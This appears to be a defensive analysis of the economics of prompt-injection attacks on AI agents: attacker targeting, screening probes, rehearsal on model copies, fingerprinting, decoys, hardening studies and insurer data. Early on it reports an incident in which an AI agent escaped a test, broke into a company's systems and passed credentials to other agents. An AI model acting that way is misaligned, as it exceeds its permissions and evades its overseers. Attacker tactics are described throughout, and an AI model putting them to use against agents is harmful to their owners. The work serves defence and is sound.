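Failed attempts may also lead to detection, though the evidence for this is weak. Fagerland found the October hacker through an exposed control panel. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* describes a novice who broke into 14 organisations and whose own logs revealed his identity and location. Choosing targets more carefully wouldn't have helped either hacker.

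An attacker may fail many times without consequences. Wiz and Irregular thought the four or five attempts their harder sites required were unlikely to set off alarms. lucavauda recounts a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing. Hugging Face's monitoring connected the warning signs but rated them too low to wake the staff on call.

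Account bans could matter more. If an account costs $20 and lasts for ten failed attacks on average, each failure costs $2, which would make screening worthwhile in the earlier example even if the attacks were free. Attackers can avoid bans from AI providers by running an open model on their own computers, but the company they are attacking can still ban them if its agent serves only customers with accounts.

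A failed attack may also expose the method. Suppose an injection text would earn another $20,000 if it kept working, and one failure in 10,000 leads a developer to block it. Each failure then costs the attacker an average of $2 in lost future income, even though sending the text costs almost nothing. An attacker with valuable text therefore has a reason to send a harmless test instruction first, since it reveals less about the method. These figures, like those for bans, are only illustrations.

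### Whether rehearsal ends the Catch-22

Herley describes a Catch-22 in which attackers need past victims in order to recognise new ones. Attackers can reduce this problem by rehearsing on a copy of the target's model, but they can't learn from it which obedient agents have anything worth stealing. How much that matters depends on how common such agents are.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 agents would obey an attack, and 100 of those can pay out $50. If each failed attack costs $2, attacking all 10,000 loses an average of $1.48 per agent. If rehearsal lets the attacker identify the 1,000 obedient agents and attack only those, the average becomes a gain of $3.20. But if only ten of the obedient agents can pay, the attacker again loses $1.48 per agent, even after rehearsal. Rehearsal therefore makes the attack profitable only when useful permissions are fairly common among obedient agents, or when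 the attacker can find out about them some other way.

The agents also have to differ in ways the attacker can detect. If all 10,000 ran the same model with the same safeguards, rehearsal would show whether the attack was worth launching but not which agents to choose.

If failed attempts are cheap, attackers can also collect the hundreds of examples they may need from real targets. Where one target in 10,000 is viable, finding 200 victims takes about two million attempts. Those attempts would cost about $40 million at $20 per failure, $8 million at $4 (roughly the October hacker's cost per site), and only $40,000 at two cents. They would also show which agents have useful permissions, which attackers can't learn from rehearsal.

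AI attackers can also build on earlier attempts. According to lucavauda, agents in the July incident left each other messages containing login details and techniques.

An attacker who can afford two million failures may not need screening scores. If each failure costs two cents and only one target in 10,000 is viable, attacking everyone is profitable when a victim is worth more than about $200. Accurate scores would be most useful for deciding which compromised agents are worth expensive work afterwards.

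### When to expect each strategy

Broadcast attacks make most sense when both the attack and the cashing out are automated, as with cryptocurrency mining or a web page with instructions for agents to send $3. If attackers of this kind regularly spent resources on probes and then skipped the targets that failed, that would be evidence against this prediction. So would a page that hides its instructions from agents that usually resist, but hiding them from people and security scanners wouldn't count, because that also helps the page avoid detection.

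Screening agents for weakness is worthwhile only if failed attacks take significant time or resources and some agents are consistently weaker than others. An old model or a missing filter is a lasting weakness that a test can reveal. If every agent obeyed one instruction in a thousand by chance, an agent that obeyed a test would be no more likely than the others to obey the real attack. The attackers most likely to screen this way should be those who need a new account or an hour's work for each customer assistant they attack. This prediction would be wrong if they returned just as often to assistants that had ignored their test instructions as to similar ones that had obeyed.

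Attackers are more likely to screen agents for value when the agents are about equally hard to manipulate but differ visibly in how much they can pay out. If every attack has a 1% chance of success and a failure costs $2, an agent is worth attacking only if success would bring in more than $198. If better models cut the chance of success to 0.1%, the minimum rises to about $2,000, so attackers have more reason to look for richer agents. If automation instead cuts the cost of a failure to two cents, the minimum falls to about $2, and poorer agents become worth attacking again.

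An attacker can also combine strategies. The October hacker targeted online shops in four wealthy countries, possibly as a rough way to select for value, and then tried more than 1,200 of them.

Agents that control cryptocurrency wallets offer a good test of whether attackers screen for value, because attackers can often look up the balance. Suppose attackers who work on one agent at a time know the balances, and the agents are equally exposed and equally well defended. If these attackers target agents holding $100 as often as those holding $100,000, the prediction that they screen for value is wrong.

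## Where to spend on robustness

A defender can use the attacker's calculation to decide which AI agents to protect first. The best choice depends on whether the attacker targets only the most profitable agent or sends the same attack to all of them. If the attacker targets only the most profitable agent, extra protection for the weakest one may achieve nothing, because the weakest agent may not be the most profitable.

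### Three deployments

Suppose an attacker pays $20 per attempt and knows, for each of three deployments, how often attacks succeed and how much a success would bring in.

| Deployment | Success rate | Gain from a success | Average gain per attempt | Average net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | $10,000 | $100 | $80 |
| B | 5% | $1,000 | $50 | $30 |
| C | 30% | $200 | $60 | $40 |

Attacks on A succeed a thirtieth as often as attacks on C, but A is still the best target. If one company owns all three deployments and loses whatever the attacker gains, an attacker with time for one attempt costs the company $100 on average.

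The company should therefore start with A. Once A's success rate is down to 0.6%, A and C each bring in an average of $60 per attempt. Improving A alone then achieves nothing, because the attacker switches to C. The company has to improve both until they bring in no more than B, at success rates of 0.5% for A and 25% for C, and then improve all three. Attacks stop paying when the average gain per attempt falls to $20, which happens at 0.2% for A, 2% for B and 10% for C.

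Each attempt still costs the company about $20 when success rates are just above those rates, but a profit-seeking attacker makes no attempts just below them, so the final improvement is worth more than its size suggests. The company has to get all three deployments below their limits, though, because an attacker who gives up on A and B will still attack C if its rate remains at 30%.

The calculation changes if the attacker broadcasts, for example by planting instructions on a web page that all three agents will read. Every agent then faces the attack, however unattractive a target it is, and the company should spend wherever a dollar prevents the most expected loss. Suppose it costs $25 to halve the attack's success rate against A and $5 to halve it against C. The spending on A saves $50, or $2 per dollar, and the spending on C saves $30, or $6 per dollar, so C comes first. Against the attacker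 who picks one target, spending $5 on C would save nothing, while spending $25 on A would cut the expected loss from $100 to $60.

Most planted instructions that researchers have found go to every visitor, so the broadcast calculation is probably the better starting point for an ordinary agent. An agent that can visibly move large sums needs the other calculation as well.

### How much protection is worth buying

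Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend on protecting one set of information. In their model, v is the chance that an attack succeeds without further spending. L is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage that a successful one would do, so the company initially expects to lose vL. Spending z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), and each further dollar achieves less than the one before. The company chooses z to maximise

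(v − S(z, v))·L − z.

A company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb prove that, for two broad families of functions relating spending to the probability of a breach, the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the initial expected loss. In these cases, a company that expects to lose $50,000 through an agent should spend at most about $18,400 on protecting it, and usually much less. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the model, mathematicians have extended this limit to many other functions, but other researchers have found exceptions.

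It isn't always best to spend the most on the most vulnerable system. Suppose spending z thousand dollars lowers an attack's chance of success from v to v raised to the power 1 + z/10. Spending $10,000 then cuts a 50% chance to 25%, but a 90% chance only to 81%. If L, the loss from a successful attack, is $100,000, the best amount to spend is about $3,600 when v is 10%, $17,900 when v is 50% and nothing when v is 90%. An agent running an old model that obeys almost any planted instruction could be like the 90% case. Adding warnings to its instructions may be a waste of money, and the owner might do better to replace the model or take away its tools.

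A very vulnerable system may also need less money because it is easy to fix. In an example from *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a manufacturer assumes that each dollar reduces risk most where the chance of a breach is 80%. For databases where a breach would cost $100 million, the guide's formulas justify spending $4 million at a 60% chance of a breach but only $3 million at 80%, because at 80% the first million removes most of the risk.

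Gordon and Loeb hold the chance of an attack fixed, an assumption that suits broadcast attacks much better than attackers who choose their targets. In the three-deployment example, cutting A's success rate to just under 0.6% makes attacks on A fail more often and also sends the attacker to C. Their model leaves out the second effect.

Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, start from the thief's side. Their thief knows a secret flaw in a product that many organisations use, and robs them one after another until somebody discovers the method and the manufacturer fixes the flaw. If all the targets are alike and there are plenty of them, the flaw is worth

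(average gain per theft − average punishment per theft) / (chance that a theft exposes the method).

Suppose a theft brings in $1,000, works half the time and carries an average punishment of $100 per attempt. The thief makes an average of $400 per attempt. If each attempt has a 5% chance of exposing the method, knowing the flaw is worth $8,000, and nobody motivated by money would spend more than that to find it. Doubling the chance of exposure halves the value to $4,000. Halving the success rate instead cuts it to $3,000, because the average punishment stays the same.

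The formula gives companies a reason to report attacks. A victim that sends injection text to the model's developer reduces how long the text stays useful to attackers, although most of the benefit goes to other companies. Schechter and Smith argue that the victim can benefit too, because a thief planning a series of robberies will leave organisations known for sharing information until last, and may be caught before reaching them.

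They also consider a thief who robs many targets at once and loses everything if anyone notices in time. An attacker would be in a similar position if a planted page directed every agent's payment to the same account, which a bank could freeze. If each extra target adds one percentage point to the chance of losing everything, the thief does best by attacking about 50. If it adds two points, the best number falls to about 25 and the expected takings halve. A sensible thief will therefore attack fewer targets when victims report thefts quickly and banks freeze accounts quickly.

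### Attacks that move elsewhere

A company rarely knows all its weaknesses. Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore's *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009) models a defender who has many possible weaknesses and is unsure which are easiest to exploit. In each round, the attacker exploits the easiest one left if the attack is profitable. The defender can fix weaknesses in advance or wait for attacks to reveal them.

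Waiting for attacks and then fixing the weaknesses they exploit can cost less than fixing every weakness first. Suppose an agent has ten possible weaknesses that cost $5,000 each to fix, and only three are easy enough to be worth exploiting. A company that knew which three would pay $15,000 to fix them. A company that doesn't know can fix all ten for $50,000, or wait for three attacks and fix each weakness afterwards. If each attack does $8,000 of damage, waiting costs $39,000, including repairs. If each does $20,000 of damage, waiting costs $75,000, and fixing everything first is cheaper. A company might reasonably wait if it has capped what its agent can spend, but not if one theft could ruin it.

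Böhme and Moore use payment cards as a real example. In the mid-2000s, British banks introduced cards with a chip and a PIN, which made stolen and copied cards harder to use in shops. Fraud in British shops fell, but it rose in phone and internet purchases, where nobody checks the chip, and in countries whose machines still relied on the magnetic stripe. Internet shopping was growing quickly, so some of the increase in online fraud would have happened anyway. The rise in fraud abroad is better evidence that criminals moved, because they could keep using copied cards there.

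Ransomware may be a more recent example. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) analyses claims by companies that bought cyber insurance through it. Of the ransomware attacks whose starting point At-Bay could identify, 38% began with a virtual private network (VPN) in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. A VPN lets staff connect to company systems remotely. None of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025 began with an email. At-Bay credits better email filters for this and thinks attackers turned to methods more likely to work.

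The frequency of ransomware claims rose by about 19% over the same two years, so blocking email attacks didn't reduce the total. That fits the idea that attackers moved to other methods, but much of the increase in late 2025 came from one group, Akira, which had found a very effective way into SonicWall VPN devices. Akira might have used it even if email attacks still worked.

Attackers who switch targets usually gain less, since they would otherwise have chosen the new target first. When A's success rate drops to just under 0.6%, the attacker switches to C, and the average gain falls from $100 to $60. If A and C have different owners, A's owner saves $100 and C's owner loses $60. A's owner would be willing to pay up to $100 for protection that saves the two owners only $40 combined.

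Moving an attack can increase the total harm, because victims often lose more than the attacker gains. Suppose C holds medical records that a thief can sell for $200, but the theft does $15,000 of damage to patients. An attack on C then does $4,500 of harm on average, compared with $100 for an attack on A. By protecting only A, its owner would save $100 and make everyone else $4,500 worse off.

### Comparing protective measures

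An attack is profitable only if its success rate multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost of an attempt. To make A unprofitable, a defender can cut the success rate from 1% to 0.2%, cut the gain from $10,000 to $2,000, or raise the cost from $20 to $100.

| Measure | What it mainly changes | Who can take it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing exposed servers | How many attackers can reach the system | The company running it | Instructions planted in pages and emails |
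| Limiting permissions and payments | The gain from a success | The company running it | Repeated small thefts |
| Requiring approval | The success rate | The company running it | Requests that look routine |
| Retiring old models | The success rate | The company, or the developer by withdrawing them | Flaws in the surrounding software |
| Hardening by training | The success rate on every deployment of the model | Mainly the developer | New kinds of attack |

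**Closing exposed servers** is the obvious first step for a company that has any, because scanners look for them constantly and a login requirement costs little. Wiz says many AI tools have no login when first installed, and advises companies to treat any such system on the internet as already compromised. It also recommends blocking outgoing connections where possible. In the attacks on its decoys, blocking them would have stopped the signal telling attackers that an agent had obeyed, as well as the download of the mining software. Neither measure does much to protect an inbox assistant that must read strangers' emails and send replies.

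**Limiting permissions and payments** has a predictable effect. If software outside the model enforces a $2,000 cap on A's payments, the cap holds whatever text an attacker invents, whereas a measured success rate of 0.2% is only an average over the attacks that testers tried. But the cap has to cover a whole day or week, or an attacker can take $2,000 repeatedly. It also doesn't protect data, which an agent can leak without making a payment.

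**Requiring approval** works only as well as the person approving. To cut A's success rate from 1% to 0.2%, the approver would have to stop four out of five fraudulent payments. That may be realistic if the agent asks about a few large payments to new recipients, but it is less likely if the agent asks about every invoice and the approver gets used to clicking yes.

**Retiring old models** can improve robustness greatly. Anthropic measured a hundredfold gap between two of its models working in a browser. Retirement helps most against broadcast attacks, which succeed against any agents that are still weak. Replacing an old model that can only look up opening hours may be a poor use of money.

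**Hardening by training** means attacking a model on purpose and training it on the attacks that work. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that collecting more successful attacks doesn't necessarily produce a more robust model. The study used two existing programs to attack the same small model. One succeeded on 69% of the training tasks and the other on 33%. After a standard kind of training on the collected attacks, new attacks succeeded up to 47.5% of the time against the model trained on the more successful program's attacks, compared with 27.5% for the other. The likely reason is that both programs mostly reworded a few tricks that already worked.

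PIPETTE's attacking program therefore earns an extra reward for finding a new trick. Another language model describes how each successful attack worked, and the system catalogues these descriptions. An attack that the catalogue already covers earns little extra reward. The researchers then train the target model on the collected attacks mixed with ordinary tasks. The model learns to look for instructions in incoming text and to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. It earns the main reward only if it finishes the user's task without obeying the planted text, so it can't earn that reward by refusing everything.

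He and colleagues tested the results on tasks they hadn't used in training. Their strongest attack program could make up to 248 attempts on each of 40 tasks, improving its text after each failure.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Ordinary tasks completed before | Ordinary tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 2.5% | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 70% | 5% | 93.8% | 92.8% |
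| gpt-oss-20B | 92.5% | 10% | 50.5% | 49.5% |

Successful attacks fell seven- to fourteenfold, and ordinary work was barely affected. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 40 tasks. Qwen's 5% rate represents two successful attacks, and the true rate could be as high as about 17%. The attacking program also ran on a small model with 4 billion parameters, so a stronger attacker might succeed more often.

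These rates describe a whole series of attempts, so they aren't comparable with the 1%, 5% and 30% in the three-deployment example. If each attempt cost $20, all 248 would cost nearly $5,000, and an attacker with a 10% chance of success would need a gain of about $50,000 to break even. But all three models are open, so an attacker can make most of the attempts cheaply on a copy.

The study also tested defences that leave the model unchanged. In CaMeL, one model plans the agent's actions from the user's request alone, while another model with no tools reads the untrusted text. CaMeL therefore limits permissions as much as it resists manipulation. The following results are from tests of a 4-billion-parameter model against prewritten attacks.

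| Defence | Attack success | User's task completed despite the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% |
| PIGuard, a filter that detects injections | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% |

The filter discards everything in a suspicious document, including the parts the user needs. CaMeL blocks some legitimate actions that depend on what the agent reads. A company should count this lost work among a defence's drawbacks. A company that rents a closed model usually can't train it the way PIPETTE does, so it may have to choose between defences like these and tighter permissions.

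### Evidence from insurers

Insurers can compare their customers' security with later claims. The data mostly cover ordinary break-ins and fraud, so they are an indirect guide to AI agents.

The clearest difference is between companies with and without exposed login pages. *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports figures from the insurer Coalition, which has more than 100,000 policyholders in five regions or countries. Companies whose VPN login page was open to the internet were three to four times as likely to have an incident as those without one. Companies with exposed remote desktop software, which lets someone operate a computer from elsewhere, were three to eight times as likely to have a claim.

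Some of the difference probably comes from other traits of the companies that leave these pages exposed, which may also be slow to install updates or be larger, with more staff to deceive. But insurers may refuse to cover the worst cases, which would make the data understate the gap. Even a large ratio can mean a modest sum. Suppose a company without an exposed page has a 1% annual chance of a claim and one with an exposed page has a 3.5% chance. At Coalition's average loss of $116,000, the exposed company would lose $2,900 more a year on average. If exposure causes only half of that difference, closing the page saves $1,450 a year. That would easily justify changing a setting, but perhaps not replacing a system.

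At-Bay gives some evidence that attackers look for exposed devices. A SonicWall device was present in 86% of Akira's attacks in 2025, and many went from entry to encryption within hours or minutes. At-Bay infers that Akira chose victims by device, with little regard for their size. This is plausible, but At-Bay doesn't report what share of all its customers had a SonicWall device, so readers can't judge how unusual 86% is.

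The evidence for constant monitoring is weaker. Every company that Akira attacked but failed to encrypt had staff or contractors watching its systems around the clock. But At-Bay, which sells a monitoring service, doesn't report how many companies with such monitoring Akira did encrypt. Similarly, 60% of Akira's victims had leading security software on their computers, but it's hard to tell whether the software helps without knowing how many other companies had it.

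Victims of payment fraud who report it quickly are more likely to recover money. Of those who told At-Bay within three days, 70% recovered at least some money, compared with 27% of those who took more than 30 days. Frauds that people notice quickly may also be easier to reverse, so speed may not explain the whole gap. An agent that pays bills unattended could delay discovery by weeks, so a prompt alert about unusual payments is a cheap and useful addition to a payment limit. At-Bay also blames missing approval steps for a rise in fraud at mid-sized companies, but doesn't compare companies with and without them.

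Totals are even harder to interpret. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) attributes 7% of losses to known software flaws, down from 25% in late 2024. The share may have fallen because companies got better at installing updates, or because other losses grew. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* says that businesses are twice as likely to have an incident as five years ago, despite spending more on security. Companies buy more protection when attacks increase, so this doesn't mean the spending was useless. An insurer could get much better evidence by offering a security measure free to a randomly chosen half of its customers and comparing claims between the two halves.

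### Whose losses count

A company running one agent mainly wants to stop attacks on that agent, so sending an attacker to another target works as well as deterring the attacker altogether. The company should start with permissions and payment limits, which it controls and which work even when the model fails. If attackers choose among targets, visible protection helps the company more than the same protection hidden, because only visible protection persuades them to go elsewhere.

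The same company has too little reason to prevent losses that fall on others. When a shopper's agent makes a fraudulent purchase, the merchant often pays. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of Gordon and Loeb's model that includes such losses. Suppose spending z thousand dollars divides the chance of a breach by 1 + z. A company that expects to lose $20,000 with no spending should spend about $3,500. If others would lose another $60,000, the best amount for everyone together is about $7,900. A company may therefore spend too much on diverting attackers and too little on protecting its customers and trading partners.

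A model developer gains nothing when an attacker moves from one of its customers to another, although it may gain when the attacker moves to a rival's model. Training that costs $1 million and protects 100,000 deployments costs $10 per deployment, and few of those customers could buy the same protection at that price. The developer should concentrate on attacks that work across many deployments and on getting customers off old versions. It can't know what each agent is allowed to spend, but it can require approval and set low payment limits by default.

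Insurers also bear losses across many companies, so they have a reason to discourage attacks altogether. Schechter and Smith suggest that insurers charge lower deductibles and pay claims only if the victim promptly shares information about the attack. They also warn that one automated attack could produce many claims at once, particularly if all the insured companies rely on the same monitoring firm. An insurer whose customers all run agents on one model would face a similar risk.

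A regulator should count the harm to everyone, including people who have no contract with the company. A good rule would allow less risk as the possible damage rises, for example by requiring stronger tests or human approval above a certain payment limit, and would also cover agents that hold sensitive data but little money. A uniform limit on attack success rates would work poorly. If the limit were 2%, C would need a fifteenfold improvement, while A would already comply and remain as profitable to attack as before. Regulators can also make attacks less profitable everywhere by requiring banks to freeze stolen funds quickly and companies to report the methods used against them.

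## Making an attacker's screening unreliable

Defenders can also make it harder to tell which AI agents are worth attacking. In the earlier example with a $2 loss per failure, an attacker lost $1.48 per target by attacking every agent, but made 34 cents per target by using a probe that passed only 5% of the worthless agents. If defenders caused the probe to pass more than 22% of them, screening would lose money too, and the attacker would have no profitable option. When a failure cost only two cents, the attacker did better by attacking every agent than by screening, so making the probe less reliable would not have helped.

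### Decoys

A decoy wastes the effort of an attacker who mistakes it for a real target. Herley suggests planting decoys to lower the density of viable targets. He assumes that a success earns 20 times what a failure costs, and that the attacker's scores rank a viable target above a non-viable one 90% of the time. Under these assumptions, he calculates that lowering the density from one in 100 to one in 1,000 cuts the share of the population that the attacker successfully attacks by a factor of 45, while lowering it from one in 100,000 to one in a million cuts that share by a factor of 3,500.

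The lower density accounts for a tenfold fall in each case, and the attacker's caution for the rest. Each tenfold fall in density raises the lowest score worth attacking by about 1.27 standard deviations. The scores of viable targets follow a bell curve, whose tail thins out faster and faster, so each increase removes a larger share of the remaining targets.

| Density of viable targets | Share of viable targets worth attacking |
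|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 51% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.007% |
| 1 in a million | 0.00002% |

The 3,500-fold figure has little practical importance, because the attack already yields almost nothing at one in 100,000. Even in a population of 200 million, the attacker would expect less than one victim.

The 45-fold drop in victims applies if defenders fix nine in ten viable targets. Decoys instead lower the density by enlarging the population, which leaves all the real viable targets in place, so the number of real victims falls only about 4.5-fold.

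Even a tenfold dilution takes nine decoys for every real target if the decoys look like average targets. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet for exposed Ollama servers for a year and found 16,059 on the last day, in February 2026. Diluting those servers tenfold would have required about 145,000 decoys.

Defenders need far fewer decoys if the decoys look like especially good targets. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents are viable and Herley's other assumptions hold. Without decoys, the attacker hits 51 of the 100. Adding 90,000 average-looking decoys cuts that to 11, while adding 2,000 that look exactly like viable agents cuts it to zero, because there are then 20 decoys for each viable agent and the attacker's losses on them cancel the gain from one success.

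### Whether attackers recognise decoys

*Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested AI attackers on networks containing widely used open-source decoys. Attackers without special instructions recognised 19% of the decoys. Attackers told how to interpret known signs of a decoy recognised 97%, and mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. The instructions made the difference, since both groups encountered nearly the same signs.

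If attackers recognised 97% of the 2,000 decoys in the example, only 60 would still fool them, and the attack would remain very profitable. New decoys might be harder to recognise, because the instructions covered signs that researchers had already documented. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) mentions attacking agents that skip any machine they suspect of being a decoy, so defenders also have a reason to make real servers look like decoys.

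A more convincing decoy is riskier to run. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* warns that attackers could use an overly permissive decoy to harm other targets, but that the owner of an obvious fake learns almost nothing from it. *SoK* (Bridges, Muñoz and Henriksson, 2025) examines how far language models can ease this problem by simulating a realistic system.

Simple decoys may be enough for today's scanners. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes four fake Ollama servers that ran for 84 days with no language model behind them. Two gave fixed replies and drew visits from 1,799 internet addresses, almost as many as the 1,859 that visited the other two, which could do sums and repeat words on request. These counts include any visitors who recognized a decoy, so they don't show how many were fooled.

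Some decoys are meant to protect one system. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, built a mock database with a debugging page that leaked a working login key, and had a small AI model try to steal the records. The model stole them in all 20 trials. Removing the page, the ordinary fix, stopped every theft. Leaving the page up with a fake key that triggered an alarm also stopped every theft, and it identified the attacker and cut off its access in 19 of 20 trials.

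The placement of decoys also mattered. In a separate test, a model ignored decoys placed beside the real leak and took the working key. In another, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key tried the fake one and lost its access, so companies that serve other people's AI agents can't assume that only criminals will try fake keys. All of these tests used small models and a single mock system.

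*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more elaborate system, AgentSnare, which leaves clues leading attackers to a fake machine simulated by a language model. AI attackers with three attempts at each of 15 tasks never broke into the real target. Like Ghifiardi's experiment, this one shows that a decoy can help protect one system. Neither experiment tested Herley's claim that decoys make a whole population less profitable to attack.

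### Diversity

Herley also considers viable targets that don't all share one weakness. In his example, an attacker hits 34% of viable targets when the same attack works on all of them. He then divides them into 20 equal groups, each vulnerable to a different attack. The density of viable targets for any one attack falls to a twentieth, so the best slope rises from 11 to 220 and the attacker hits only 1.96% of viable targets. The number of victims falls about 17-fold, although just as many people are vulnerable.

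The model leaves out the cost of developing attacks, so the 17-fold fall holds even if AI can write all 20 for free. In the earlier population of 10,000, where a success brought in $90 and a failure cost $10, one shared weakness earned the attacker $1,770. With 20 separate weaknesses, each attack would earn about $3.50, so it would be worth writing only if it cost less than that to develop.

Fingerprinting is a greater threat to this defence. Suppose each of the 20 groups consists of 500 agents running a different model, and the attacker can tell which model each agent runs. The attacker can then send each attack only to the 500 agents it suits. One in 100 of those is viable, as in the undivided population, so the attacker again hits 34% and earns $1,770 before other costs. If identifying the models costs ten cents per agent, $770 is left, enough to spend about $38 developing each of the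 20 attacks. Diversity therefore protects against an attacker who can write attacks cheaply as long as the attacker can't tell the groups apart, but offers little protection otherwise.

Diversity also protects less when failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker, who can then try all 20 attacks on every agent. Different models may also share weaknesses, as when the same promotional passage influenced all six models in the ToolTweak experiment. And diversity can mean using less robust models. If one model is much more robust than its competitors, everyone might be safer running it, at least until somebody finds an attack that works.

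### Hiding the model or faking its answers

An operator can instruct an agent not to name its model, but fingerprinting can often identify the model anyway. An attacker who can't identify the model could rehearse on all three main model families, or send the agent a test instruction. Operators probably gain more by hiding payment limits and approval rules, which rehearsal doesn't reveal.

Defenders may do better to give attackers false answers than to refuse to answer. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) studies programs that generate many attack prompts and use another model to judge which ones worked. That model can easily recognise a refusal, which helps the program improve its next attempt. The researchers' defence instead answers a suspected attack with a harmless reply that looks like compliance.

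The tests covered three attack programs on two models, with 50 tasks for each combination. One of them, GPTFuzz, recorded 23 successes on the first model when the defence refused, but only ten were genuine. When the defence gave fake answers, GPTFuzz recorded 48 successes, none of them genuine. On the second model, its genuine successes fell from ten to one. The other two programs had succeeded on 6% to 16% of tasks, and the fake answers reduced that to zero on both models.

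These attacks tried to obtain harmful text, which is hard to check automatically. A fake reply wouldn't help against an attacker seeking a payment, who can easily check whether the money has arrived. The defence also does nothing while an attacker rehearses on an undefended copy. The study didn't measure how often honest users would receive misleading answers.

A similar trick might work against test instructions. If planted text asks an agent to open a web address, the defender could open it from a sealed-off computer, making a resistant agent look obedient. A larger share of the agents that are worthless to the attacker would then pass the test.

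### Hidden protection and visible protection

Hiding which targets are protected can help even those that aren't. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden inside a car. If the owner reports the car stolen, the police switch on the transmitter and follow its signal. Nothing on the outside of the car shows that it has one, so thieves must treat every car as a risk.

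NBER's summary of the study, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), reports that police recovered 95% of stolen cars with Lojack, compared with roughly 60% of all stolen cars. After Lojack was introduced, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area. Other causes may have contributed, but rates of other crimes didn't change noticeably when Lojack arrived. The researchers estimated that every three devices installed in central cities prevented one theft a year.

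Such a small number of devices could have this effect partly because professional thieves handle many cars. If 2% of cars have a transmitter, a workshop that strips 50 stolen cars a year has a 64% chance of receiving at least one. In Los Angeles, police used the device to find 53 such workshops.

Ayres and Levitt estimated that an extra device brought society benefits worth up to 15 times its cost. The owner and insurer received less than a tenth of the benefit, so drivers bought far too few.

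In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars were protected because Ford installed the same device in certain new models in some states, and its dealers advertised which ones. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that theft risk fell by 48% for protected cars, but that 18% of the prevented thefts moved to unprotected cars. An earlier version, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), had estimated that most of them moved, so the size of the displacement is uncertain. By the 2013 estimates, visible protection prevented many more thefts than it displaced.

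A fake payment credential would be a closer equivalent of a hidden transmitter than a robust model is, because an attacker who fails against a robust model can just try another agent. The credential would sit in an agent's files and alert a bank when someone used it. If 2% of agents carried one and each alert led the bank to freeze $5,000 of the attacker's money, each theft of credentials would cost the attacker $100 on average. But car thieves also risked prison. An attacker who loses only a disposable account has much less to fear, and will test stolen credentials through accounts that hold no money.

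### Detecting probes and charging for them

Scanners often send prompts that real customers rarely would. About three-quarters of the prompts sent to Elzer and colleagues' decoys were sums, greetings or requests to repeat or reverse text. A company could set an alert for a visitor who asks its booking assistant to multiply seven by eight.

Defenders have false positives too. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 conversations a day, ten of them with scanners, and an alert catches nine of the ten but also flags 1% of customers. It would produce nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones. The company might reasonably limit the tools available in a flagged conversation, but not ban the visitor. Alerts are much more reliable on a decoy that has no customers, though some of its visitors will be researchers.

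In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a login to a decoy triggered an alert that blocked the attacker from the real service about 0.3 seconds later, while a legitimate user completed all 100 of its requests. The attacker could have avoided the block by probing from one address and attacking from another.

That also weakens limits on requests per address. In Elzer and colleagues' study, 65% of addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, and a typical visitor sent two or three requests to a decoy over the whole period. A limit of ten requests a day would stop the heaviest scanners, one of which sent more than 63,000, but it would barely affect the rest. Ten requests are also enough for some fingerprinting methods.

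Limits work better when each new identity costs something. Herley points to a proposal by Dwork and Naor to attach a small cost to every email, which would burden spammers far more than ordinary senders. If an attacker had to probe 500 agents to find one worth $500, as in the earlier example, a cost of more than $1 per probe would make the search unprofitable. A company could ask new users for a $2 deposit and return it after their first genuine purchase.

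An attacker could pay with stolen cards or use hijacked customer accounts, and some honest customers would leave rather than pay a deposit or prove their identity. These checks therefore make more sense for an assistant that can issue refunds than for one that only answers questions about opening hours. They don't stop attacks through planted web pages, because the agent goes to the attacker's page and the attacker never has to pass a check.

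### Publishing robustness scores

A public table of how well each model resists prompt injection could help attackers choose targets. An attacker who knows which models are weak can fingerprint agents and concentrate on the ones that use those models, or look for companies that have announced that they use one. The Mexican study gives this worry some support, since thieves seem to have responded to public information about which cars had protection. Customers who can't switch quickly from a low-scoring model could suffer most.

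But attackers can often measure a model's robustness by renting it. If a good test costs $1,000, an attacker planning to target 10,000 agents spends ten cents per agent. A small company choosing a single agent would spend the full $1,000, and it may not know how to run the test. Publishing the result therefore saves the buyer much more per agent than it saves a serious attacker. It does help less capable attackers, who might not have run a test at all.

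If buyers take scores into account, publishing them can also give developers a reason to improve. Anthropic's published attack success rates have fallen greatly between some versions, but publication may not be the cause, since developers have other reasons to make their models safer. Publication could also encourage developers to train for the published test without fixing other weaknesses.

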